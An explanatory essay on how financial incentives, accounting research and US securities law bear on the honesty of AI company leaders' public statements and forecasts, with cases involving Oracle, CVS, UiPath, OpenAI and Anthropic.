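CBS News' *Another Reason to Cut Executives' Stock Options* reports some figures from Srivastava's research. The average chief executive at a restating company held options worth about $50 million, or 46 times salary, compared with $9 million, or six times salary, at similar companies that did not restate. Restatements were 43% more likely when the options were worth 53 times salary and 56% more likely when they were worth 136 times salary, so the risk grew much more slowly than the value of the options. These figures can't be extrapolated to Amodei, because his stake is worth over a thousand times his total pay for 2025 and consists mostly of shares.

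Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, reviewed ten studies of whether executives' equity is linked to false accounts. Eight found some link, but they differed on whether it came from shares, vested options or unvested options. Some pairs of studies used similar measures and many of the same years, yet reached opposite conclusions.

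Companies whose chief executives have large stakes are hard to compare with other companies because they differ in many ways. Suppose shareholders sue 10% of large companies and 2% of small ones over their accounts, whatever the chief executive owns. Suppose also that 80 of 100 chief executives with large stakes run large companies, compared with 20 of 100 with small stakes. The group with large stakes will face 8.4 lawsuits on average and the group with small stakes 3.6, even though the size of the stake has no effect.

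Armstrong and colleagues therefore compared chief executives in similar circumstances. They calculated how much each one's shares and options would gain if the share price rose by 1%, and sorted these incentives into five levels. They then formed 4,559 pairs of chief executives whose incentives were at different levels but whose companies were alike in size, debt, growth prospects, board structure and other respects. The data covered 2001 to 2005 and included far more companies than most earlier studies.

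Lawsuits and SEC enforcement actions were more common where incentives were larger before the matching, but Armstrong and colleagues found no such pattern for lawsuits, enforcement actions or restatements afterward. Where there was a clear difference, the chief executives with smaller incentives usually had more of these problems.

| Comparison | Irregularity | Cases with larger incentive | Cases with smaller incentive |
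|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs one level apart | Restatement, following year | 119 | 153 |
| Highest level and the one below | Restatement, following year | 31 | 55 |
| Highest level and the one below | SEC enforcement, same year | 9 | 29 |

A large shareholder might avoid fraud because she would lose so much if someone exposed it. But the matching could not include unrecorded traits, such as an executive's appetite for risk. Armstrong and colleagues calculated how strong such a trait would have to be to undo each result. The restatement result of 31 against 55 would lose statistical significance if the trait changed the odds of having the larger incentive by a factor of only 1.37. The enforcement result would remain significant up to a factor of 6.26. An unrecorded trait could also conceal a real link between equity and fraud. The data are better evidence that large stakes have no strong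 general tendency to cause false accounts than that they prevent them.

The choice of years explains part of the disagreement with Efendi and colleagues, who studied the end of a bubble, when many executives had an inflated share price to defend. Most of the 2001–2005 period came after prices had fallen and Congress had tightened the rules on accounting. When Armstrong and colleagues applied their matching method to an earlier study's sample of SEC cases, they found more enforcement actions among chief executives with the largest incentives. That result was fairly sensitive to unrecorded traits, but it shows that matching alone does not remove the link.

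The two teams also used different measures. Armstrong and colleagues combined shares and options, while Efendi and colleagues singled out options that were already profitable. Wharton's online publication, Knowledge at Wharton, describes later research suggesting that options encourage misreporting because they reward risk as well as a higher share price. An owner of ordinary shares bears the full loss if a gamble fails, so two executives with equal incentives by Armstrong and colleagues' measure can still differ in their willingness to gamble.

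Auditors may explain more of the disagreement. Jayaraman and Milbourn, in *CEO equity incentives and financial misreporting*, found that larger equity incentives were associated with more misreporting only where the auditor had little expertise in the company's industry.

Like the riskier companies in Efendi and colleagues' study, AI developers have high valuations and keep raising money, although their founders hold mainly shares. Auditors check the developers' revenue but not their chief executives' predictions of when AI will surpass humans. If Jayaraman and Milbourn's finding extends to speech, a financial motive should therefore distort such predictions more than it distorts the accounts.

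### What finance chiefs admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. Of those surveyed, 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to report smoother earnings. A majority said they would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing analysts' consensus forecast for the quarter.

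The executives preferred changing the business to changing the accounts. One of the researchers said this had surprised the team, according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. A company can postpone research or repairs to meet a profit target and still report accurate accounts, so an auditor would have nothing to object to. This behavior is close to what Stein's theory predicts.

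*Earnings quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 169 finance chiefs of listed companies, who estimated that about 20% of companies manage their earnings in any given period. *The misrepresentation of earnings* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2016) reported the same survey with finance chiefs of private companies included, nearly 400 people in all. They believed that about 20% of companies intentionally distort their earnings while staying within the accounting rules, typically by 10% of reported earnings. A company that reports a profit of $100 million might therefore have made about $90 million without the distortion. *CFOs & earnings misrepresentation*, from Emory's Goizueta Business School, lists motives including raising the share price, meeting targets, and improving the finance chief's own pay and career.

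The 78% is striking because people usually have reason to understate their own bad conduct, but the question covers a wide range of behavior. An executive who once put off a minor purchase until January could answer yes, as could one who canceled a valuable research program. The researchers also ran the survey in late 2003, two years after Enron collapsed, when admitting to an accounting trick was much more embarrassing than admitting to a budget cut. Some of the apparent preference for changing the business rather than the accounts may reflect what felt safe to admit.

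The 20% figure has a different weakness, which is that finance chiefs were guessing about other companies. They know how someone could adjust the numbers, but they cannot see their competitors' internal records. They may also like to think that others adjust the numbers more than they do.

Nor can any survey uncover a motive that the respondent hasn't noticed in herself.

### Deceptive language in earnings calls

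Listed companies usually hold a quarterly conference call in which the chief executive and finance chief discuss results and answer analysts' questions. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) tried to identify deception from the words these executives used. They studied nearly 30,000 transcripts from 2003 to 2007, according to Temin and Company's note on an article in *The Economist*.

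The researchers labeled a call deceptive if the company later restated its accounts for a serious enough reason, and truthful otherwise. They then counted words in categories that psychologists and linguists had linked to lying, built a statistical model from some of the calls, and tested it on others. Executives on the calls labeled deceptive referred more often to general knowledge and used fewer mildly positive words.

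The model beat random guessing by 6–16%. It did at least as well as models that look for fraud in the accounts, though Zakolyukina (2012) describes those models' ability as modest. An earlier version of the research, which used only the question-and-answer part of each call, reported accuracy of 50–65%.

*Linguistic Deception Detection*, a review on the linguistics blog Language Log, called the research "a terrific piece of work". The research is still of little use for judging a single speaker. Suppose 100 of 2,000 calls are deceptive and a model classifies 65% of both kinds correctly. It will flag 65 of the deceptive calls, but also 665 of the 1,900 honest ones. Only about 9% of the flagged calls will be deceptive, compared with 5% of all calls, so an accusation based on a flag would usually be wrong.

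The labels are also imperfect, because a restatement proves that the accounts were wrong but not that the person on the call knew it. Some executives may have repeated false figures that a subordinate had given them. Researchers studying forecasts about AI would not have restatements to use. They could label each forecast by whether it came true, but a model trained on those labels would learn to recognize people who were wrong rather than people who were lying.

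Vagueness may be easier to judge than deceit. Edmans and colleagues cite Cohn, Gurun and Moussawi (2016), who found that chief executives with stronger short-term concerns made product and client announcements with filler words in place of specific positive details, and that investors reacted to these announcements less. A reader can check whether an AI company's announcement gives a release date, a price or a result that others can reproduce.

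### Optimism that turns into fraud

Schrand and Zechman (2011), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, found that many frauds began with an optimistic bias that was not necessarily intentional, whereas the other studies mostly treat a misleading statement as a choice that an executive makes for gain. They examined 49 companies that had faced SEC enforcement action over accounting. About a quarter of the misstatements met the legal standard for intent from the start, including famous frauds such as Enron and Tyco. In the other three-quarters, as Schrand and Zechman describe them, the first misstatement reflected the optimistic bias, which then left the company in a position where its executives were more likely to misstate the next results on purpose.

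Suppose Larkfield earns $1.0 million in its first year, but Mara reports $1.2 million because she is sure that several late customers will pay, and they never do. In the second year the business earns $1.1 million, but Larkfield must subtract the missing $0.2 million, so an honest report would show $0.9 million, a quarter less than she reported the year before. Mara has told investors to expect $1.3 million. To report that, she would have to invent $0.4 million, twice her original mistake, and this time she would know that the figure was false.

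At each stage she might tell herself that next year's growth will fill the gap. She could sincerely believe in the business throughout, even after her accounts had become fraudulent. Evidence that an executive believed in her company's future therefore does not settle whether she told the truth about its current condition.

The sample contains only companies that the SEC caught, so it doesn't show how many overconfident executives made an early mistake, admitted it and moved on. That number could be large. If 1,000 executives began with overoptimistic accounts and 37 ended up committing fraud, early overoptimism would rarely lead to fraud.

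This research implies that observers can learn more from the first time an AI leader's forecast fails than from the forecast itself. A leader who said that a system would arrive by a certain date can admit the error or quietly redefine the system so that the forecast appears to have come true. She may have believed the original forecast in either case, but only redefining the system puts her in Mara's position, where she has to use each new statement to protect an earlier one.

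### Judging one leader from an average

The 20% increase that Edmans and colleagues found is an average. It could mean that every chief executive who planned to sell released slightly more news, or that a fifth of them doubled their announcements and the rest changed nothing. Even if each of them released 20% more, about one in six announcements in the month of a planned sale would be there because of the sale, and nobody could tell which ones.

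A longer record would not help much either. If a chief executive's announcements varied from month to month only by chance, a researcher would need roughly 70 months with sales to detect a 20% increase reliably. The average chief executive in the study had 2.4 vesting months a year, so this would take about thirty years, longer than almost anyone keeps the job. A researcher could detect only a much larger change in behavior from one person's record.

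The restrictions on selling Anthropic's shares are also less useful for this purpose than vesting dates, because the first restriction can end early, once the company reports its first-quarter results. Good news and permission to sell could then coincide without anyone planning it. A fairer test would use dates the company fixed long in advance and compare the founders' statements with those of leaders at other AI companies who could not sell at the time.

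Researchers would also have to count statements made outside company announcements, because AI leaders make many of their boldest predictions in interviews, essays and testimony. Edmans and colleagues kept announcements from companies themselves and left out news that the media produced. The method for judging tone compares the number of positive and negative words, so it would probably classify a warning that AI could kill everyone as bad news, even if critics such as Serazio are right that these warnings help sell the product.

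Even clear evidence that a leader timed a statement around a share sale would be evidence only about why she made it then, and would not show that she disbelieved it. She could publish an essay the week before selling shares because she knew it would raise the price, and still believe all of it.

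## What disclosure law and lawsuits show about misleading statements

A lawsuit can sometimes show what an executive believed, which the timing of share sales cannot. Once a judge lets a case proceed, the company usually has to hand over emails, minutes and internal forecasts. Before that, investors must persuade the judge that someone made a kind of statement the law forbids. US law sets different standards for interviews and prospectuses, so a sentence that is lawful in an interview can lead to costly liability in a prospectus.

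### Disloyalty, fraud and strict liability

Delaware's rule against misleading shareholders comes from fiduciary duty. In *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), shareholders of the lender Mercury Finance claimed that its directors had overstated profits for years and that the company had lost virtually all of its value, about $2 billion. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because the directors had not been asking shareholders to vote on anything. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and allowed the shareholders to file an amended complaint. It held that directors breach their duty whenever they knowingly spread false information that harms the company or its shareholders.

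An honest mistake does not breach this duty. In *Dohmen v. Goodman* (2020), the same court added that if the directors had not asked investors to vote, the investors must prove that they relied on the false statement and lost money because of it. Both are hard to prove for thousands of shareholders at once.

Most investor suits therefore use Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. It applies to both private and listed companies, and it covers interviews as well as filings if investors are likely to act on what they hear. Investors must show that a statement was false or misleading about something important to a reasonable investor, and that the speaker knew this or was reckless. They must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money when the truth came out. Investors in a heavily traded company need not have heard the statement, because courts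 presume they relied on a share price that reflected it.

Intent is usually the hardest part to prove. Since 1995, investors have had to set out facts that support a "strong inference" of intent before they can see any of the company's internal documents. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much harsher. It covers the registration statement for a public offering, including the prospectus. If the document contained an important false statement, or left out something important that the rules required, the company must compensate buyers for their losses, even if everyone involved made an honest mistake. Directors, the officers who signed the document and the banks that sold the securities can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable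 care, but the company cannot use this defense.

Suppose Larkfield lists its shares at $50, and its prospectus says the software handles 40 languages when it handles 25, because an engineer misread a spreadsheet. The share price falls to $30. Someone who bought at $50 can claim $20 a share without showing that Mara knew about the error. Someone who paid $70 on the second day can also claim at most $20 a share, because the law ignores any amount paid above the offering price. Larkfield can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Neither buyer would recover anything for the engineer's mistake under Rule 10b-5.

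Section 11 covers only registered securities. The seven suppliers that privately bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed would have to rely on Rule 10b-5 or their own contracts.

### Praise, opinions and forecasts

Courts do not punish vague praise, which they call "puffery", on the theory that no sensible investor relies on it. The line between puffery and an actionable claim is blurry. Investors sued UiPath, a software company that had rebranded itself as an AI-powered "Business Automation Platform", over its claims that a turnaround was working. A&O Shearman's *SDNY Dismisses Securities Fraud Claims Against AI Company* (2025) reports that Judge John Cronan treated "meaningful outcomes" and "larger, more strategic deals" as too general to be actionable, but thought claims of "better execution" and improved "deal quality" were closer calls.

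A sincere opinion can still mislead investors. In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal, and the government later sued over them. The Supreme Court held that an opinion is false if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false fact, but not merely because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can also mislead by leaving out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to be told. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful implies that it has made some serious inquiry, such as asking a lawyer, but it need not mention that one junior lawyer disagreed.

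Under this standard, a leader who says she believes AI will surpass humans by 2028 is not liable if she means it and has some basis for it. Investors would have to show that she privately expected something else or concealed a serious problem with her reasons, such as a contrary finding by her own research team.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts by listed companies extra protection through a safe harbor. It applies if the company labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Because either condition is enough, several federal appeals courts have read the law as protecting even an insincere forecast that carries meaningful warnings. To meet the first condition in an interview, a speaker must say that results may differ and point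 listeners to a document containing the warnings. Few people do that on a podcast, but they can still rely on the second condition.

The safe harbor doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering or statements by private companies, and it doesn't bind the SEC. In November 2026 it therefore didn't cover OpenAI's forecasts or those in Anthropic's prospectus, although an older, judge-made doctrine lets specific warnings offset a forecast. After a company lists, the safe harbor generally covers its ordinary forecasts, so a founder can speak about the future with less legal risk once the public owns shares whose price may respond to what she says.

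### Half-truths and silence

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a company that stored fuel oil had not told investors about a coming international limit on the sulfur in ships' fuel. Demand for its storage later dropped, and its share price fell about 41%. Investors sued, arguing that SEC rules had required the company to disclose the threat. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the part of Rule 10b-5 on false and misleading statements prohibits half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out, but not silence alone, even when another rule requires disclosure. The Court compared silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

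Section 11 goes further by imposing liability for leaving out anything important that a registration statement had to include, so silence is much riskier in a prospectus than in an interview.

A warning can be a half-truth if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data. Investors later claimed that the company already knew a consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had done so. A federal appeals court accepted this theory in 2023. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed some of the claims and let others continue (*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2026).

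These rules give cautious lawyers a reason to advise their clients to say little. An AI company that publishes nothing about a dangerous model may escape liability when no rule requires it to disclose, but if it publishes one reassuring test result and omits two alarming ones, investors could sue over that statement.

### What a company can say before it lists

A company planning to sell shares to the public generally cannot offer them until it publicly files its registration statement, apart from private discussions with large institutions. Sending the SEC a confidential draft does not lift this ban. After the public filing, executives can promote the shares in meetings, but written offers must go through the prospectus or follow special rules. The company can complete sales only after the SEC declares the registration statement effective.

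The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, which makes it difficult for founders who often speak in public to stay within the rules. An interview can count as an offer if it excites interest in the company, even if it never mentions shares. A private company can keep publishing the factual information it normally gives customers, such as product announcements, but this exemption does not cover forecasts. If a company breaks the rules, buyers may be able to return their shares for a refund within a year, or the SEC may delay the offering.

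Google's founders gave an interview to *Playboy* in 2004, shortly before the company filed to go public. The magazine published it while the SEC was still reviewing the offering. Google responded by reprinting the interview in its prospectus, which made the company responsible for the interview's contents under Section 11.

These restrictions make it harder to test whether leaders make bolder forecasts before raising money. A founder who goes quiet before a listing may be following legal advice. Private funding rounds are a better test because companies are freer to publicize themselves around them.

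### Five statements by Mara

Suppose the matter is important to investors, and Mara says each of the following things about Larkfield or, in the last case, says nothing.

| What Mara says | In an interview a year after listing | In the prospectus for the listing |
|---|---|---|
| "We are changing how the world communicates." | Lawful, as puffery | Lawful, as puffery |
| "I believe we will match human translators within two years." | Lawful unless investors prove she knew it was false | Lawful if she believes it and does not hide facts that undermine her reasons |
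| "Hospitals use our translations unchecked," when staff correct most of them | Fraud if she knew or was reckless | Larkfield is liable even for an honest mistake |
| "Our software could mistranslate a drug dose," when it already has | Possibly a fraudulent half-truth | Possibly a half-truth, with no need to prove intent |
| Nothing about a safety test that the software failed | Usually lawful | Unlawful if the rules required her to disclose it |

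The claim about hospitals is the easiest to prosecute, because an investigator can count the translations that staff corrected. The two-year forecast could move the share price far more, but it carries much less legal risk.

A prediction that AI might kill everyone counts as a forecast. An investor who sued over it would also find it very hard to explain how the warning raised the share price and how the truth later lowered it. So the lack of successful lawsuits over these warnings is almost no evidence either way about whether they are sincere.

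### Oracle's bondholders

The most important test so far of what an AI infrastructure company must tell its lenders involves Oracle, which sold $18 billion of notes and bonds to the public in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Oracle raises 18 billion in second biggest bond sale this year* (2025) reported that companies had sold more than $190 billion of high-grade debt that month. Investors were accepting unusually little extra interest for taking risk.

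About two weeks before the sale, Oracle had signed its $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing. To deliver that capacity it needed enormous data centers. The prospectus supplement, dated September 24, warned that Oracle "may incur additional indebtedness in the future". About seven weeks after the sale, according to the bondholders, Oracle obtained $38 billion of loans for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin that would serve the contract. Insurance Journal reported in January 2026 that the bonds had then lost value and begun trading at yields like those of lower-rated companies. (When a bond's price falls, its fixed interest becomes a higher yield for the next buyer.)

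The Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan and other Oracle bondholders sued in a New York state court on January 14, 2026. They named Oracle, its chairman Larry Ellison, its former chief executive Safra Catz, its chief accounting officer Maria Smith and 16 banks that had sold the bonds. Their main complaint is that Oracle hid its need to raise a "significant amount of additional debt", according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Is Sued Over Disclosures Tied to 2025 Bond Offering* (2026). They argue that it was misleading to say Oracle "may" borrow more when it was already planning to.

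The bondholders also accuse Oracle of hiding how much it depended on OpenAI. *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026) reports their claim that OpenAI accounted for about $300 billion, or about two-thirds, of the $455.3 billion in future revenue that Oracle had under contract in August 2025. Oracle attributed the jump in contracted revenue to "certain significant cloud contracts", which a reader could easily take to mean several customers of similar importance.

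The suit relies on the Securities Act, so the bondholders do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They describe all the defendants as strictly liable, but Ellison, Catz, Smith and the banks can argue that they checked the documents with reasonable care. The bondholders have not said how much they are seeking in damages. If a court found that the omissions had lowered the bonds' price by one percentage point, the loss on $18 billion of bonds would be $180 million.

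Oracle declined to comment when the bondholders sued. Its strongest defense is probably that the documents warned of more borrowing, and that no buyer could have thought Oracle would build data centers on this scale without it. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the $300 billion contract with OpenAI on September 10, two weeks before the bond sale, so a buyer who read the financial press knew the most important fact Oracle supposedly hid. Oracle can also argue that exploring a loan is different from deciding to take one, and that the bonds fell because investors grew more worried about AI spending in general.

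On December 2, 2026, Justice Andrew Borrok refused to dismiss the case. According to an account of the decision that Ehsan cites, Borrok wrote that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" about the source of its contracted revenue. At this stage a judge asks whether the bondholders would have a valid claim if their allegations were true. Borrok did not decide whether they were true or whether Oracle is liable.

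The complaint about future borrowing will depend on what Oracle was planning on the day of the sale. The word "may" in Oracle's warning will be difficult to defend if its executives were already arranging the $38 billion, but the warning was accurate when given if they began in October. The bondholders can now demand the internal documents that would settle this, and those documents may also reveal terms of the OpenAI contract. Ehsan notes that Oracle's contracted revenue has since reached $664 billion and that Oracle still has not published OpenAI's share.

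Even a victory for the bondholders would not establish that Ellison or Catz lied, since Oracle could lose over an honest mistake. In a second suit, which a Delaware court unsealed on December 4, an investor accuses Oracle's leaders themselves of raising the share price with optimistic statements about data centers, playing down delays and equipment shortages, and in some cases selling stock. Mensah (2026) reports in *Oracle lawsuit seeks US$2bn from Ellison over AI buildout* that the investor is seeking about $2 billion from Ellison and others, and accuses Catz of making about $1.8 billion from share sales. No court has tested these claims. Catz could have sold for ordinary reasons, and the studies of vesting dates show that it is hard to infer a motive from one person's sales.

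### Why some investor suits survive

CVS Health, a US pharmacy and insurance company, must also answer a claim about a half-truth, but for allegedly saying too little about AI rather than too much. Its investors say it improperly denied insurance claims using AI and prior authorization, which requires patients to get approval before treatment. BLB&G, a law firm that represents investors, says the alleged denials targeted expensive requests for care after a hospital stay. Meanwhile, CVS attributed its results to factors such as "strong underlying performance".

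On August 27, 2026, Judge Margaret Garnett dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed. She wrote that these programs had saved CVS "a whopping $1.1 billion", according to BFA (2026), the law firm that brought the suit. CVS had named specific causes of its success but did not mention these programs. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* says the surviving claims concern "actionable half-truths".

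Oracle had faced a similar accusation in a 2018 suit, *City of Sunrise Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Oracle Corporation*. Investors claimed that it explained the growth of its cloud business without mentioning that it had pressured customers to buy cloud services. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case in 2019 and later allowed part of a revised version. Troutman Pepper's *Northern District of California Delineates When Affirmative Statements Can Create a Duty* (2021) calls the surviving theory "extremely narrow". In all three cases, a company explained a good result and, investors alleged, left out an awkward cause. Companies don't have to explain their results in this much detail, but if they do, they can be sued over what they omit.

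Investors have done worse when they accused companies of exaggerating what their AI could do or how well an AI strategy was going. UiPath's investors sued after its shares fell sharply in May 2024, when the company brought back its former chief executive and cut its revenue forecast for the year by $150 million. They said the executives wanted to hide past mistakes and keep their jobs. Judge Cronan replied that nearly all executives have such motives and that the investors had identified no internal report contradicting the public statements.

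He also rejected the claim about UiPath's investment in its sales staff, because the later admission that some investments had "fallen short" did not show that the company had lied earlier. He let the investors amend their complaint. The court dismissed the suit for good in September 2026, finding that the new version still did not show intentional deception, as Law360's *Software Co. UiPath Beats Investor Suit Over Sales For Good* reports.

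Two other dismissals in 2026 were similar. Paul, Weiss' *TELUS International Wins Complete Dismissal of Securities Fraud Class Action* (2026) describes a suit over more than 30 statements that allegedly exaggerated the company's AI capabilities and prospects. The judge found neither an actionable misstatement nor adequate evidence of intent. Mealey's *Judge* (2026) reports that a New Jersey judge reached a similar result in a case against a data engineering company.

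The dismissal of a shareholder suit against the server maker Super Micro is weaker evidence about AI claims. Law360's *Super Micro Fraud Suit Dismissed Over Vague Allegations* says the shareholders accused the company of violating an earlier settlement with the SEC over its accounting. The judge found their allegations too vague, and the company has won only "for now".

A nursing home case shows how much the choice of statute matters. Investors alleged that a company had inflated its revenue through improper Medicare billing. Mealey's *Partial Dismissal Granted In Investors’ Suit Alleging Improper Medicare Billing* (2026) reports that the judge allowed the Securities Act claims over financial misstatements but dismissed the fraud claims because the investors had not adequately alleged intent. Oracle's bondholders have the same advantage over UiPath's shareholders, since they do not have to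 show intent.

Investors who win an early ruling can still lose the case, as happened in another suit against UiPath. An investor accused the company of misrepresenting its ability to compete with Microsoft. Judge Denise Cote first let the case proceed, but dismissed it after the two sides had exchanged documents and the investor had revised his complaint. She found that he had not adequately alleged misleading statements or fraudulent intent, according to Bloomberg Law's *UiPath Gets Investor Suit Dismissed After Exchange of Documents* (2025).

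### Regulators and false claims about AI

Regulators can act on misleading statements even if no shareholder sues. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed restaurant technology company, had misled investors about a system that took drive-through orders by voice. Presto presented the system as its own technology while another company supplied the speech recognition for every unit in use. It later said that its own version eliminated human order-taking, although people had to step in for most orders. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not fine the company, partly because Presto was in poor financial condition.

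In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors also charged the founder of a private company, Albert Saniger, whose shopping app, Nate, had raised more than $42 million. He allegedly told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers did nearly all of them by hand. If the charges are true, this is the kind of lie that fraud law handles best, because somebody knew how many purchases the software completed and he gave investors a different number.

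The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Because it protects consumers, it does not have to show that anyone bought shares. It also does not have to prove intent. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which claimed in its advertising that its software could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC said the software was only 53% accurate in a test on general text.

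In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC has not found that either company deceived anyone.

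The inquiry could cover statements that investor suits rarely address. Suppose a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, but skips the tests for one. The share price may never move, but the FTC could still call the promise deceptive. This makes a precise safety promise legally riskier than a bold forecast about when AI will surpass humans. That helps enforcement but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

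### False claims that never reach a court

Presto, Nate and Workado all made claims about what their products could already do, which an investigator could compare with a record. Forecasts about powerful AI can't be checked this way until their date arrives, and even then being wrong doesn't make them lies. Courts therefore have the most trouble judging these forecasts, which may be the statements that matter most to an AI company's valuation.

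Investors also seldom sue while they are making money, so the number of lawsuits is a better measure of falling share prices than of lying. Suppose 100 AI companies make bold claims and 20 of them are lying. During a boom, the share prices of ten of the companies fall sharply, and lawyers sue all ten. If two of those ten are lying, eight honest companies are sued and 18 lying ones are not. If the market then crashes and all 100 share prices fall, lawyers might sue dozens more companies, even though no more of them are lying than before.

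Private companies face fewer shareholder suits over misleading statements, because their shares trade rarely and a few large investors can settle disputes quietly. A leader's testimony to legislators can mislead the public without giving any shareholder a claim, though knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. A statement that hides a danger to people outside the company may also never cause investors a loss.

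Most suits that survive a motion to dismiss end in settlements. The company pays without admitting wrongdoing, often with insurers' money, and many of the internal documents remain confidential. A settlement doesn't show whether the company was honest, because it might have settled to avoid either the cost of a trial or a verdict against it. News of the rulings is also selective. BFA announced the CVS decision after winning most of what it needed for its clients, and Paul, Weiss announced the TELUS decision after winning for the defense.

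Dismissals are just as hard to interpret. UiPath's investors lost partly because they could not describe internal reports they had never seen. Their loss shows they lacked evidence of intent, but it doesn't prove that the executives were honest.

The law probably influences what companies say more before anyone sues than after. Lawyers edit a prospectus line by line because the company is liable for honest mistakes in it, and nobody does the same for a podcast. Lawyers also advise companies to list every serious risk, so a warning of catastrophe in a prospectus, such as the one in Anthropic's, is weaker evidence of what the company's leaders believe than the same warning given without a lawyer asking for it.

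## What AI leaders have said, to whom, and how it turned out

AI leaders express most of their views in interviews, essays and social media posts rather than in a prospectus. Many of these statements have dates, so readers can check who was listening, whether the company was raising money at the time, what the speaker lost by making the statement and whether it came true.

AI companies raise money so often that a bold statement made near a funding round is weak evidence of a financial motive, unless the same leader was noticeably less bold at other times. Anthropic, for example, announced rounds in March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026, so anything its leaders said in that period came within about three months of a round.

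### OpenAI and the government "backstop"

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that she hoped the federal government would help finance the company's computing. She spoke of a "backstop", meaning a government guarantee that would reassure lenders and make borrowing cheaper. Critics took this as a request for a bailout. Friar wrote the same night that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout for AI, and Sam Altman posted that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

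Altman's denial was accurate but narrow. On October 27, OpenAI had asked the White House in a letter to expand a tax credit to cover data centers and to provide grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers in the supply chain. Altman acknowledged in his post that the company had discussed guarantees for chip factories.

OpenAI changed its message once taxpayers were listening as well as financiers. That weakly favors the financial explanation, since a need for cheap money explains both the request and its quick withdrawal. But Friar's original remark implied that private lenders alone might not fund the plan on good terms, which is the opposite of hype and awkward for a company to admit while it is raising money.

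In the same post, Altman predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, and the company reported in January that it had. OpenAI later replaced his total for compute commitments, $1.4 trillion over eight years, with a target of $600 billion through 2030. The first figure averages $175 billion a year and the second about $120 billion if it covers five years, though both could describe one plan in which spending rises steeply after 2030. Investors could check the revenue forecast within eight weeks, while the compute total extended years into the future. The different outcomes would fit the idea that leaders are more honest when they expect to be checked, but two forecasts are a tiny sample.

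### Company leaders against other forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. The forecasts came from AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. He also graded himself, using an article from March 2025 and the formal forecasts he later gave to a research panel. Where possible, he used public results such as test scores and revenue.

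| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time | End of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
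| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most other people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were generally the only group that overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when a leader promised something in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

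A self-interested forecast can still be accurate, because leaders see results that outsiders don't. Suppose Larkfield's software will match human translators in three years. Outsiders who know only the current version guess six. Mara has tested the next version and privately expects three years, but she tells investors two. Her biased claim is off by one year, while the outsiders' unbiased guess is off by three. A sensible listener would add a year to her estimate instead of ignoring it.

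Todd's results are evidence against the view that leaders' forecasts are mostly hype. They don't show that the leaders were honest, because the measures all depend on AI having improved faster than most people expected. A leader who always said "soon", regardless of what she believed, would have scored well in these 18 months and badly in a slow period. If markets fully disciplined leaders, their forecasts would have erred in both directions, but they erred mostly in the profitable direction.

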